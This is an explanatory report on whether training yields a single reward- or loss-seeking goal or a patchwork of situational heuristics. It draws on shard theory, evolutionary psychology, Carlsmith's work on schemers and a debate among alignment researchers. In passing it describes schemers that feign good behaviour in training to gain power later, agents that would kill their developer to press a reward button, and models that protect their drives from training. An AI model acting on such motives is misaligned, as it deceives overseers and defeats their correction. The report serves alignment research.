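# Patchworks of situation-specific heuristics versus a single loss-seeking goal

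## What the claim says

A neural network that does well on many different tasks may have a single goal, to do well on the score used to train it, and work out in each situation how to achieve that. Or it may have a large collection of separate habits and drives, each of which operates in its own kind of situation and none of which is about the score. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies whether AI systems pursue the ends their developers intend, disagree about which of these training tends to produce. The two kinds of network can behave alike during training and differently afterwards.

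Two coding assistants, both trained on programming tasks and scored on the code they submitted, could write unit tests (short programs that check whether a piece of code works) for different reasons. One calculates that including tests will raise its score. The other has a habit of writing tests after producing certain kinds of code, such as a function with several branches. The submitted files look the same, but the assistants would behave differently if tests lowered the score, say on a throwaway script where the grader penalises length. The first would leave the tests out, while the second would still write them unless training had also given it a habit of omitting them from throwaway scripts.

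### What training acts on

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable values, called parameters, and gradient descent is the usual way to set them. It runs the network on some examples and computes a loss, which measures the network's error. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with new examples. When a language model learns to predict text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so the loss is near zero when the model was confident in the right word and large when it was confident in a wrong one.

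In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a grader gives the result a number called the reward, and training then updates the model to make highly rewarded actions more likely in similar circumstances. The grader can have several parts. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay on how to infer motives from training, considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a separate network that rates outputs. Loss and reward are both training signals, and for this report they differ only in that training pushes loss down and reward up.

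Both numbers depend only on the model's outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on every training input get the same score, whatever happens inside them. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of measuring motives, because as long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developers wanted, nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether a model is pursuing the reward or the objective itself. A network's internals can still affect where training goes next. Each update depends on them, so two networks with equal outputs and different wiring will generally change in different ways at the next step, and many training setups also penalise large parameters directly.

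*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a trained model need not want reward just because training selects for high reward. On this account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. When a robot is rewarded for putting trash in a can, the update strengthens something like "if trash is in the centre of view, grab it", which doesn't refer to reward. Training that selects for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as it favours seeking reward.

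Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might feign good motives during training, accepts that the structure of training does not determine what goal a model ends up with. He still thinks it natural to start by treating goals close to reward as more likely than others, because such goals lead to highly rewarded behaviour, especially in a model with situational awareness (knowledge that it is a model in training, and of how it is scored). Turner's argument removes a bad reason for expecting reward-seekers, but it does not show that they are unlikely.

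### Signal-seekers, patchworks and their neighbours

A signal-seeking goal is a single goal, active in every situation, of scoring well by the training signal. It is usually called loss-seeking in a network that predicts and reward-seeking in reinforcement learning. The term covers a family of goals because, as Carlsmith notes, reward-seekers might care about different components of the reward process, such as the judgment of human raters or a number stored in a database, and would then behave quite differently once those components diverged.

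A heuristic is a learned rule or drive that responds to features of a situation without working out what the training signal favours. It consists of a response and a gate that determines when the response occurs. For the habitual assistant, the gate detects branching code and the response is to write tests. A patchwork is a set of heuristics that together produce the model's behaviour. Proponents of shard theory, which describes human values in much this way, call such drives shards.

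Neither definition specifies how much a model reasons. A heuristic's response can include long and flexible planning. The habitual assistant may reason for pages about which inputs are likely to break its function, but it does not reason about whether testing will raise its score. A signal-seeker need not reason from scratch every time. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an analysis of models that aim to do well in training, points out that such a model can cache most of its reasoning about how to score, in effect keeping the conclusions as habits. *The behavioral selection model* observes that it must still recognize when to override those habits, or it will never act differently from a bundle of heuristics.

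The two possibilities differ in what happens when a habit stops improving the model's score. If the model drops the habit because it no longer scores well, that is evidence of a single goal of scoring well. If the habit persists, that is evidence of a patchwork, or at least of a score-seeking model that failed to detect the change. The distinction is hard to test because habits built by training mostly do improve the score during training.

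General reasoning ability is the first of three other properties that are easy to mistake for a signal-seeking goal. Carlsmith describes people as having a repurposable engine for working out means to ends, which often lets them do a decent job on an unfamiliar task at the first attempt. He expects AI systems with human-level breadth to have one too. Such an engine serves whatever end is active at the moment. Since a patchwork can give it a different end in each situation, evidence that a model plans well is not evidence that it plans for reward.

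A network's world model, its internal representation of how things are and how they respond to action, is also distinct from a goal, even when it includes accurate knowledge of the grader. Turner's trash-collecting agent could know that pressing a button delivers its reward and have no drive to press it. A model can likewise describe its scoring rule when someone asks, and then act without using that rule.

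A model might also have one fixed goal that is not about the signal. Carlsmith calls a model a "schemer" if it scores well now in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. His "training saint" pursues the thing that the developers reward, such as gold coins in a game, with no interest in the reward itself. A model might also have learned to seek gold things in general, which works equally well as long as coins are the only gold things it meets. Each of these models has a single goal active everywhere, but none is a signal-seeker, so ruling out a patchwork doesn't show that a model seeks its signal. The schemer is especially hard to distinguish from a signal-seeker because it does attend to the score, though only as a means.

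### Clean and messy goals

Writers on AI risk often picture an agent as having a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-pursuing engine" made up of its world model, planning ability and other skills. Changing the contents of the slot changes what the agent wants, and the engine smoothly pursues the new goal. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. In the messy kind, goal-directed behaviour emerges from a tangle of locally activated heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say where the goals stop and the skills and beliefs begin. For example, a person may not want a cookie until they pass the jar, and may follow "honesty is the best policy" without ever calculating whether it is. Carlsmith says he is not fully clear about the distinction, and he treats it as a spectrum with people somewhere in the middle.

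He expects advanced systems to stay partly messy because two pressures conflict. The need to adapt across very varied environments favours explicit reasoning about means and ends, while the need to act quickly and with little computation within a particular range of environments favours local rules. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons out every trade, even though the same rules would work badly in the cryptocurrency market. Every real mind, including a very advanced AI system, has limited resources and has met a limited variety of environments, so more explicit reasoning will not always be an advantage.

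Carlsmith's argument rests on plausibility rather than measurements, and it weakens as developers widen the range of training tasks. It also supports messiness, which is slightly different from a patchwork. A network is messy if its goals and abilities can't be separated, and it is a patchwork if no single goal is active in every situation. A tidy network could still be a patchwork if it used a different goal for each kind of task, and a messy one could still pursue the score in every situation. The argument therefore makes local heuristics likely but leaves open whether anything overrides them when the score requires it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) described the misaligned behaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like the behaviour of systems centred on doing well in training and evaluations. If that is right, the mixture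 may be shifting towards score-seeking.

Messiness can also affect performance. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal advocate who wants the wages for charity, and Fred loves doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do it better, because Bob's compassion will affect how he handles the animals, however hard he tries. Carlsmith uses the case to question whether a schemer would perform as well as a model that cares about the task, though he concedes that spies and people who work only for the money often perform very well. The same question arises for a model that does every task only for the score. It might perform better with drives aimed at the tasks themselves, in the situations those drives fit.

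### Slack

A model that scores a little below the maximum can survive training if there is enough of what Carlsmith calls slack, the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less reward than it could. He compares two firms. One fires anybody who falls behind in generating profit, so those who remain focus intensely on profit, or on what their supervisors take for profit. At the other, employees drink martinis at lunch, pursue pet projects and need to bring in some money only now and then. That "this kind of model would get less reward than it could" is therefore a strong reason to expect that training will not produce it when slack is low, but a weak one when slack is high.

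He distinguishes slack from the variety of situations that training covers, and the distinction matters for patchworks. Variety determines whether a heuristic ever loses reward. Suppose again that a model gets reward for gold coins and that coins are the only gold things in its training. A drive towards gold things in general then gets the maximum reward, and no amount of strictness will remove it. A new situation would remove it, such as one with gold cupcakes that are easier to reach than the coins. Slack determines whether training removes a heuristic that does lose reward, such as one that makes the model sometimes chase red things in the original environments and so collect fewer coins.

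Carlsmith gives no way to measure slack and warns that the idea may be misleading. He tentatively thinks that pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, leaves less slack than later reinforcement learning does, and that developers could reduce slack by training for longer and on more data.

### The three claims

The case for patchworks, as a rival to the signal-seeking goal, rests on three claims:

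1. A patchwork can perform as well as a signal-seeker across a broad range of tasks.
2. A patchwork costs a network less to represent.
3. Where a patchwork does fall behind, it does so only in edge cases, situations so rare in training that handling them badly hardly changes the average score.

The claim of equal performance is almost trivially true if the patchwork can be any size. *Physics of RL* (2026), a mathematical toy model of how reward-seeking might emerge, points to the limiting case, in which a model could memorise a table of good actions for every training environment and never represent reward. Such a table is a patchwork with one entry per situation. It scores perfectly in the situations it has stored but gives no guidance in any others. The claim becomes interesting only if the patchwork fits inside a real network and handles tasks that are similar, but not identical, to the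 training tasks.

That is why the complexity of representing a motive matters. It also matters as a tie-breaker, because if several kinds of motive score about equally well, as Redwood Research argue they can, something other than the score has to decide which of them training produces. One measure of complexity is description length, the number of bits needed to specify a policy (a rule that says what to do in each situation). A patchwork's description has to include every gate and every response. A signal-seeker's description includes its goal once, plus enough knowledge of the grader, and enough machinery for applying that knowledge, to turn the goal into the right action everywhere. It is not obvious which description is shorter. Both the Redwood analysis and *The behavioral selection model* argue that a single goal has an advantage because it applies in all contexts, and the argument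 that training compresses many heuristics into one goal starts from this advantage. But a goal as short as "get a high score" may belong to a network that takes many bits to specify, because the network also has to represent what earns a high score in a legal summary, a proof and a web page.

A heuristic can act at once, whereas a signal-seeker that has not cached the answer must first work out what the grader will reward. A patchwork could therefore be faster and still take more bits, so anyone who argues that it is "cheaper" needs to specify whether they mean time or bits.

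The claim about edge cases is the easiest to put in symbols. Let c stand for a situation and p(c) for the share of training that consists of that situation. The average gap in performance is then

gap = Σ p(c) × [loss of the patchwork in c − loss of the signal-seeker in c],

with the sum taken over all situations c. In reinforcement learning, read "loss" as the shortfall from the highest available reward, and take c to be the task as the trainer sets it, since what happens later in the task depends on the model's own actions.

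To illustrate the weighting with invented numbers, suppose the throwaway script with the length penalty makes up one training task in 100,000, and the patchwork scores 5 points lower on it than a signal-seeker would. That adds 0.00005 points to the average gap between them. If the patchwork is also 0.001 points worse on an ordinary kind of function that makes up a fifth of training, that adds 0.0002 points, four times as much, even though the failure on the script is 5,000 times as large when it occurs. Gradient descent applies the same weights, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If each update uses 1,000 examples, about 99 updates in 100 will contain no such script and so will put no direct pressure on the model to handle it properly. A large failure in a rare situation can therefore persist through a lot of training.

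Terms in the sum can also be negative. If the patchwork is better on the common function by 0.001 points, because its rules of thumb are quicker or more reliable there, that advantage offsets four failures the size of the script's. A patchwork can therefore match or beat the signal-seeker on average and still fail badly in particular situations. In these terms, slack is roughly how large a gap can remain after training.

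Rare situations can still matter if there are enough of them. Twenty thousand situations, each as rare as the script, together make up a fifth of training, and a loss of 5 points on each would add one point to the gap. Fixing them one at a time would take twenty thousand corrections, each under very weak pressure. A single change that improved all of them, such as a general disposition to check what the grader will reward, would receive the combined pressure. So whether edge cases protect a patchwork depends on whether one change can fix many of them.

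The formula also leaves out anything a model never tries in training. According to *The behavioral selection model*, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without having tried certain tricks that would have raised their reward, so no update favoured those tricks. And p(c) measures only how often a situation occurs in training. A situation that made up one training task in 100,000 may come up every day once the model is in use, and the 5-point loss that hardly affected the training average will then recur every day.

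## Human motives under natural selection

Human evolution is an example of selection on a single measure producing many separate motives. Natural selection favoured whatever raised reproductive fitness, as training favours whatever improves a network's score. Yet people have no general desire to leave as many descendants as possible. Instead, they get hungry, feel lust, fear predators and dote on their children, and each of these drives is triggered by different circumstances. Training a network on a single measure might likewise produce a patchwork of drives.

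Fitness resembles an average training score. Symons (1990) explains in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that fitness is a property of a design of animal, not of an individual. It is the average number of offspring that animals of that design produce. One person's number of children depends partly on luck, so it is weak evidence of the design's fitness, just as the score on one training example is weak evidence of how well a policy performs on average.

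### Why selection did not produce a wish for offspring

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the variety of human societies comes from a single underlying rule, such as "maximise the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied in different conditions. Symons replies that no brain could work by such a rule, any more than a chess program could consist of the rule "win", which is correct but doesn't specify which piece to move.

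Cosmides and Tooby (1995), in *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior*, give a computational reason to expect many specialised programs, each of which responds to particular cues. The more general a procedure is, the more alternatives it has to consider, and their number grows very quickly. Ten options at each of six steps already make a million sequences, and the effects on descendants take far more than six steps to play out. Learning by trial and error doesn't solve the problem when the errors include eating poison or misjudging a predator. Different domains also need different rules, since a good rule for choosing food doesn't help in choosing a mate or settling a quarrel. An example of a specialised program is a herring gull chick's pecking at the red dot on its mother's beak, which causes her to regurgitate food without either bird needing to know anything about fitness.

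Even unlimited computing power would not have let human ancestors pursue fitness directly, because they lacked the necessary information. An agent cannot base its choices on a quantity it can neither perceive nor predict, however strongly that quantity shaped the agent. Symons makes this point about age, arguing that selection could not build a mechanism that detects a woman's age as such, only mechanisms that detect visible features that reliably went with age in ancestral environments. Fitness is much harder to detect than age. When an ancestor chose between two fruits, they could taste the sweetness immediately, but any effect on the number of surviving grandchildren lay decades ahead and depended on a great deal else. Even in hindsight, a single life would not have revealed fitness, because fitness is an average over many animals.

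The chess comparison rules out a brain that contains only a fitness goal, but a signal-seeker can also have specialised knowledge, just as a chess program can have both the goal "win" and a large store of chess knowledge. The argument from missing information is stronger because it applies even to an ancestor with excellent knowledge of food, mates and enemies, but it stops applying as soon as an agent can predict the signal.

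Cosmides and Tooby call organisms "adaptation executors, and not fitness pursuers". Their better-known wording, "adaptation-executers rather than … fitness-maximizers", comes from Tooby and Cosmides (1995), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, brought it into discussions of AI in 2007. One objection is that executing adaptations could be how organisms pursue fitness, just as executing instructions was how Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, pursued strong positions. But Deep Blue scored the positions it considered and chose its moves by that score, so a change to the scoring would have changed its play. According to Symons, nothing in the human brain represents fitness in this way. The desire for sex did not fade when contraception separated sex from reproduction.

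Cosmides and Tooby also make a version of the claim about edge cases, again weighting situations by frequency. They argue that a trait spreads if its benefits outweigh its harms on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jumping back from snake-like shapes lowers fitness by one unit at each of 200 harmless sticks and saves 1,000 units at one real snake. The habit is wrong 200 times out of 201 and still spreads. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that organisms will be well adapted to situations that are common and important, less so to those that are only one of the two, and not at all to those that are neither. A specialised response to a very rare situation may not even provide enough benefit to justify the energy needed to maintain it. This partly supports the idea that patchworks fail mainly in rare cases, though "rare" here means rare in the ancestral past.

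It is harder to say how well the human patchwork performs. Symons reports Tooby's remark that people cannot have behaved too maladaptively since the invention of farming, because there are now so many more of them. Anthropologists of Dunbar's school went further and collected cases in which behaviour seemed to promote fitness. Napoleon Chagnon, for example, found that among the Yanomamo of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children than other men of the same age. Symons objects that such correlations are almost no evidence about the mechanism. People who step out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, and nobody infers a drive to reproduce from that. The same difficulty arises with two networks that have equal scores. No creature with a working fitness goal ever competed against our ancestors, so the human case shows that a patchwork can do well enough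 to spread, but not that it would match a signal-seeker.

### How drives form within a lifetime

Evolution built the brain's reward circuits, which then shape what a person learns to want. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain this learning. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, describes values as influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. For example, seeing a friend smile triggers a person's reward circuits, which strengthen the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke.

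*Shard Theory*, an overview from August 2022, uses a baby to illustrate the process. The baby starts life with reward circuits laid out by the genome and a cortex with nearly random connections. It moves aimlessly until a lollipop happens to touch its tongue. The sugar activates the reward circuits, which strengthen the computations that were running just beforehand. The circuits cannot identify which of those computations led to the sugar. The overview's guess is that they strengthen whatever was active in the last 30 seconds but not just before that.

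The reward from a lollipop's sugar strengthens a computation that moves the hand towards a bright red disc in the centre of view. When another lollipop appears, the computation runs again, brings sugar again and grows stronger. Reward also strengthens random twitches from the same half-minute at first, but they don't reliably bring sugar, so they fade or survive as tics. If crying happens to bring a lollipop within reach, reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching, and the two join into a chain. A typical shard is a large collection of such chains.

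*Shard theory is it true for humans* recounts Pope and Turner's example of a baby and a pouch of juice, which shows how planning develops. The baby already grabs juice that it can see. It is also learning the layout of the room by predicting what it will sense next. One day it turns round, sees the pouch and grabs it, and the reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. After many repetitions, the baby turns round because it believes the juice is behind it, so its behaviour now depends on a belief as well as on what it sees. Later, the juice drive "bids" for plans that end in juice while another drive bids for plans to approach a friendly adult. The baby has to settle on one plan, since turning back and forth gets it neither.

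Like Turner's trash-collecting robot, the baby needs no idea of reward, though a drive towards reward itself is compatible with the theory. According to the overview, a reinforcement learner early in its development acquires some attachment to every stand-in for reward that it can represent and that slightly increases its reinforcement. A baby can represent red discs but not the activity of its own reward circuits. A learner that could represent its reward might also acquire a drive towards it.

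Shard theorists and evolutionary psychologists agree that people have many drives but disagree about where these come from. Cosmides and Tooby think that a brain with only general-purpose learning could not work, and they expect the genome to supply specialised programs for mating, parenting, threats and much else. Shard theorists think that the genome supplies crude rewards and that most of the rest is learned, partly because genes cannot locate a concept such as "death" in a brain that has yet to form it. Critics point out that even political attitudes are partly heritable. Shard theorists reply that genes can affect how readily a part of the brain learns something without encoding the result, as they presumably do with mathematical ability. The dispute matters for the analogy with neural networks because drives learned from reward are evidence about a process much closer to network training,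 while drives specified in the genome are evidence about natural selection, which works very differently from gradient descent.

In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI alignment, Pope said that most human cognition comes from learning to predict sensory input, with a little reinforcement learning on top. He compared this with a language model that first learns to predict text and then receives some fine-tuning. He also said that whatever goals GPT-4 has, minimising its prediction loss is not normally one of them.

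### Where people and trained networks differ

Contraception is the standard example of what happens when a situation absent from the past becomes common. For nearly all of human history, desire for sex and affection for the resulting infants were enough to produce children. Reliable contraception was so rare that it had almost no weight in the average that selection acted on, so selection did not adapt human drives to it. It is now widely used, and Symons observes that people in industrial societies typically reproduce far below their potential.

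Tobacco had a similar effect on the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. Symons cites a report that about half the men and a third of the women smoked, which obviously harmed their health. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back, to get 12 hours' worth of tobacco and cannabis. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and wealthier Efe men were more likely to have wives. An old reward system responded to a new substance, producing a drive that worked against fitness on most days of a smoker's life.

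Symons points out that most people have far fewer children than they could, and they know it, because everyone has heard of couples with ordinary means and very large families. People can predict how their choices affect the number of their offspring and could choose differently, but they don't want to, so ignorance does not explain the low birth rates. An agent can therefore understand the quantity that shaped it without adopting it as a goal.

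However, people acquired this understanding after selection had formed their drives. Darwin published his theory in 1859, and the few generations since then have left little time for selection to favour people who care about fitness as such. A language model can learn about training from the text it is trained on and then undergo extensive reinforcement learning with that knowledge. If it sometimes acts on a correct guess about what the grader will reward, the update strengthens its tendency to act on such guesses. According to the overview, a network cannot have a shard for a concept it doesn't represent. This obstacle applied to ancestral humans, who had no concept of fitness, but it doesn't apply to a model with situational awareness.

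The overview also gives an example in which people do know about the signal. Most adults know that heroin would activate their reward circuits intensely, and most never take it. On the shard account, they avoid it because they foresee that it would strengthen a drive for more, which would crowd out everything else they care about. Someone might likewise turn down a top law school for fear that the career would feed an egotism they already dislike in themselves. In both cases, knowing how reinforcement works helps people protect their existing drives from it.

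People's avoidance of heroin is better evidence than birth rates, because people learn from reward throughout their lives. But an adult can avoid heroin for decades, and a reward they never receive can't reinforce any behaviour. A model in training has much less control over its circumstances. The trainer sets the tasks and scores each attempt, and the model can preserve a drive only by never trying the behaviour that would score better.

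Gradient descent also makes much finer corrections than selection. Cosmides and Tooby describe selection as summing a design's results over millions of individuals and trillions of situations, and those results affect later generations only through differences between genes. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter after each batch of examples. A drive that is slightly harmful in one kind of situation could therefore persist for a long time under selection but disappear quickly in training. This leaves less room for such drives, but it doesn't clearly favour a single goal, because fine corrections can also improve a patchwork one heuristic at a time.

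People also reflect on their drives and try to make them consistent. The overview explains this as bargaining among the drives toward a common rule that gives each of them what it seeks in the situations where it applies. Moral philosophy somewhat resembles this, since philosophers test general principles against intuitions about particular cases. If the bargaining were perfect, the overview says, a person's drives together would resemble the pursuit of a single blend of values. This goal would be active in every situation, but its content would come from friendship, food, status and the other things the drives seek, not from reward. Reflection could therefore produce a unified agent from a patchwork of drives without making it seek the reward signal.

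How people come to endorse some drives and disown others is less clear. Pope told AXRP that approval from other people plays a large part. *Shard theory is it true for humans* objects that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make value learning less local than the lollipop story implies. The overview acknowledges a related difficulty. Older people get better at recognising their past mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without new punishment, yet crude reward circuits should not benefit from an adult's better understanding.

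### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis. He thinks it mostly restates what many machine-learning researchers, especially those sceptical of deep learning, already assume, which is that neural networks are sets of heuristics. In his view, its proponents are so keen to reject the picture of a perfectly rational agent that they neglect the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. He would like a theory in which simple heuristics combine into larger units that become more goal-directed at each level. Another participant in the discussion complained that the account begins with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, with little explanation of how the first become the second.

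Turner replied that he had written about the question in some detail, but only once. He said that "a set of heuristics" usually suggests shallow statistical rules, while shard theory concerns heuristics that interlock to form intelligence, and the order in which they develop. He agreed that there was a substantial gap, and said he had burned out before getting past the introductory material and had turned to experiments. One of these studied a maze-solving network, and he took it as evidence of several situational drives.

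The reply answers the charge of unoriginality better than the charge of emptiness. If a shard is any drive formed by reinforcement, then a constant drive to score well is also a shard, one that is always active, and the theory is compatible with both a patchwork of heuristics and a learner that seeks the reward signal. The overview does make a more definite prediction, that unsophisticated learners will acquire many stand-ins for reward at once, but it makes no such prediction about a sophisticated learner that already knows what its reward is.

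## The dispute over whether training compresses many heuristics into one goal

In August 2022 Turner asked other alignment researchers what would go wrong in a deliberately simple case, and what the trained agent would end up caring about. In this case, a developer takes a large network, already pretrained on several kinds of data, and trains it to control a body in the real world. The developer watches through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever the agent does something that makes them smile. The tasks get harder until the agent is generally intelligent.

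Turner thought the usual answers were too confident. One is that the agent hides its intentions, kills the developer and presses the button forever, and another is that it paralyses the developer's face into a smile. Both assume that training leaves a single powerful motive that matches how a person would describe the set-up. He expected instead a "spread of situationally-activated computations" that steer towards things that coincided with reward in the past, such as telling a joke when somebody is nearby. He was 80% confident that it is very hard to train an agent that, after reflecting on its values, would care only about familiar quantities such as reward, diamonds or happy people, and not also about something odd, such as how often it has to look at a cube in a blue room. He still thought that something would probably go wrong, but he didn't know what.

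### The argument from compression

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner had left out compression. Training selects for high reward, but in his view it also selects for policies that take few parameters to implement. Suppose two policies earn the same reward in a network with a million parameters, but one needs particular values for 1,000 of them and the other for 10,000. The smaller policy leaves more parameters free to vary, so far more settings of the network implement it, and training is more likely to find one of them. The effect is exponential, so if training picked at random among the settings that score well, a policy that took ten fewer bits to specify would turn up about 1,000 times as often. Wentworth said the same reasoning mainly explains why very large networks generalise at all.

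He took the argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed when a trained network might itself contain an optimiser. Some tasks require very complex behaviour, while training tends to favour simple algorithms. A network can be simple and still behave in complex ways if it stores a procedure that searches for good behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. In chess, a table of good moves for every position would be impossibly large, but a program that looks ahead and compares the resulting positions can be quite short. Hubinger and colleagues add that such a network can work out the important features of a task while doing it, so it doesn't have to store those either.

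Wentworth concluded that researchers could "probably rule out" Turner's spread of situation-specific heuristics, because it is much less compact than a search process with one or a few simple objectives. Those objectives would also have to produce nearly optimal behaviour on the training tasks, or training would have selected different parameters. He guessed that human values come from tens of simple proxies, and that a trained network would have fewer.

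Wentworth said that the agent might not value button presses or smiles, since other compact objectives could track reward almost perfectly during training, so his argument does not claim that trained models seek reward. His estimate for humans also allows for a small patchwork, because thirty drives triggered by different circumstances are not one goal.

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, at first agreed with Wentworth, but he expected search with a simple objective to emerge only from training on a very wide range of tasks. An agent that learns only to make one person smile gains little from a general method, so the spread Turner described is more likely in that case. Vendrov also said he knew of no direct evidence that search with a simple objective is less complex inside a network than a bundle of heuristics.

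Another participant thought the order in which a network learns things could matter more than which policy is shortest. An agent starts improving before its world model can represent reward, so its early heuristics have to aim at intermediate events. If one of them captures 90% of the available reward, a later heuristic that aims at reward itself can get at most about 1.1 times as much. A new heuristic that got ten times as much would take over even if the agent rarely tried it, but when the advantage is this small, the older heuristic may stay ahead because the agent uses it, and so reinforces it, far more often. The participant thought this would hold mainly for less advanced systems, since an agent that can plan strategically could deliberately test how well the new heuristic works. But such an agent might already have values and prefer to protect them.

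Turner suggested something similar, with low confidence. Heuristics that already perform well leave little error for gradient descent to correct, so there may be too little pressure to build a planner.

### One generator, many objectives

Pope accepted that networks compress but denied that the result has to be one fixed objective. A planner saves space by replacing a long list of stored plans with a method for producing plans, and a network could likewise replace a long list of goals with a method for producing goals. The method would take in the present situation and the network's beliefs about it, and produce a mix of objectives like those that earned reward in similar situations during training. A planner would then pursue them. Such a network would be compact and plan well, but its objectives would change with the situation. Pope thought that his own values arose in much this way.

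One participant replied that the difference was only verbal, since a person who tries to checkmate opponents in chess and outscore them in football still has the single goal of winning. Pope answered that a generator of goals is not itself a goal, just as a GPT model can produce endless sentences without being a collection of sentences. His critic was not persuaded and described a continuum from wanting to be a winner, through wanting to win this game, to wanting to make this move.

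The difference is more than verbal if the two networks would act differently in some situation. Suppose that training rewarded short answers to emails and long answers to research questions. A new task looks like an email, but according to its instructions, the grader wants a thorough answer. A generator that works by resemblance to past tasks would produce the objective of being brief, while a signal-seeker that has read the instructions would write at length. However, a generator can also take beliefs about the grader as an input. If those beliefs predicted reward often enough in training, the generator would come to rely on them and eventually behave the same way as a signal-seeker even on new tasks, in which case Pope's critic would be right.

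### The cost of computation

Turner's main objection to Wentworth was that, outside tiny mazes, a network that relied on search would constantly run out of time. He took "search" to mean examining possible sequences of actions in every situation and rating the results by a fixed objective. He argued that the network would do better to store and reuse the results of earlier calculations, and that those stored results would be shards. He added that a single pass through a network runs through a fixed series of layers with no loops, which makes search awkward, although his own example had assumed a network with some memory. People are the only generally intelligent agents available for comparison, and they don't search on behalf of one simple objective in every situation.

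Vendrov, who had by now changed his mind, made the same case in a separate essay. The usual formal measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, however long that program takes to run. By this measure, one of the simplest ways to sort a pack of cards is bogosort, which shuffles the pack until the cards happen to be in order. For 52 cards, that takes about 8 × 10⁶⁷ shuffles on average. Vendrov thought search seems natural to people because programmers, whose time is worth much more than the computer's, like short programs.

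Gradient descent works within fixed limits on computation and memory. As an illustration, Vendrov gave limits of 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the parameters to give the best approximate answer within those limits. If the model runs a search, every option it considers uses computation that could have improved a direct answer. Vendrov saw no reason to think that gradient descent favours short programs strongly enough to make up for this.

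He allowed that search may still be useful where there are few regularities to exploit, as in mazes that change at random. He also allowed that natural selection may favour short descriptions more than gradient descent does, because designs have to fit into a genome, which would make humans a less reliable guide to networks. His argument applied only to search in the strict sense of comparing several options, and a system can pursue a target without doing that, as a thermostat does. The objection is therefore strong against a signal-seeker that works out every action from scratch, but much weaker against one that has cached most of its conclusions about what scores well.

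It is weaker still for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model makes a new pass through the network for each word or part of a word, and each pass can use what the earlier ones wrote. The model can therefore repeat a step as often as it needs to. Time may still matter, since some training setups penalise long reasoning. *Physics of RL* sets those penalties aside when it assumes that a sufficiently intelligent reward-seeker will score well.

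Carlsmith has tried to estimate whether speed or simplicity matters more in training. He compares schemers with models that pursue reward or the task directly, but the method is also useful for comparing signal-seekers with patchworks. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. A schemer that spends ten of those steps deciding to aim for a good score uses about 0.1% of the available computation. A simpler goal saves a much smaller share of the model's parameters, because a trillion-parameter model that already represents a concept such as honesty should need at most 0.0001% of them to make that concept its goal. Carlsmith guesses that the extra time matters more, though he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". It might not apply if the model can do the extra reasoning in parallel with other work, or remember its decision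 from one pass to the next.

The comparison changes for a patchwork because it has to represent many goals. If each drive took up to a millionth of the parameters, 1,000 drives would take up to 0.1% of the network, not counting any gates. A signal-seeker would lose the same percentage of its computation if it spent ten steps working out what the grader wants. With only ten drives, the patchwork's share would fall to 0.001%. These percentages are hard to compare because nobody in the exchange had a way to convert parameters into computation. Carlsmith also thinks that other influences on training, such as when the developers stop it, could easily outweigh differences of this size, which matter only if training leaves little room for inefficiency.

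A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a slow way of thinking is at a disadvantage only if the slowness lowers reward, in which case speed is part of performance. If so, the speed of heuristics helps a patchwork only on tasks with tight limits on time or length. Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that gradient descent favours fast computations even when they earn no extra reward.

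### Wentworth's restatement

Wentworth decided that the word "search" was misleading people and restated his argument without it. He pointed out that good problem-solvers use methods that work on a wide range of problems, and spend little time listing possible actions and rating each one. One such method is relaxation, which drops some of a problem's constraints and uses the solution to the easier version as a guide. A driver crossing a city might find the most direct route while ignoring one-way streets, then look for a legal route close to it. Another is to break a problem into smaller ones, each of which can be broken down again.

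Wentworth argued that varied training tasks require general problem-solving, and that compactness means a network will do it with a few routines, probably just one, because a large set of rules for particular cases would be too much like a lookup table. The routine would take any goal and work out how to achieve it, as people can when they start an unfamiliar job. It might also store solutions to common subproblems and rules of thumb for particular environments.

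Vendrov agreed that methods that generate heuristics for many different problems were a strong reason to expect something like search, and he now thought it substantially more likely. But he thought the point about smaller and smaller subproblems applied only to networks with loops, which transformers, the standard design for language models, did not have. Another participant doubted that the networks of the time could learn a search routine at all. He expected programmers to build search in by hand, as they had in MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind.

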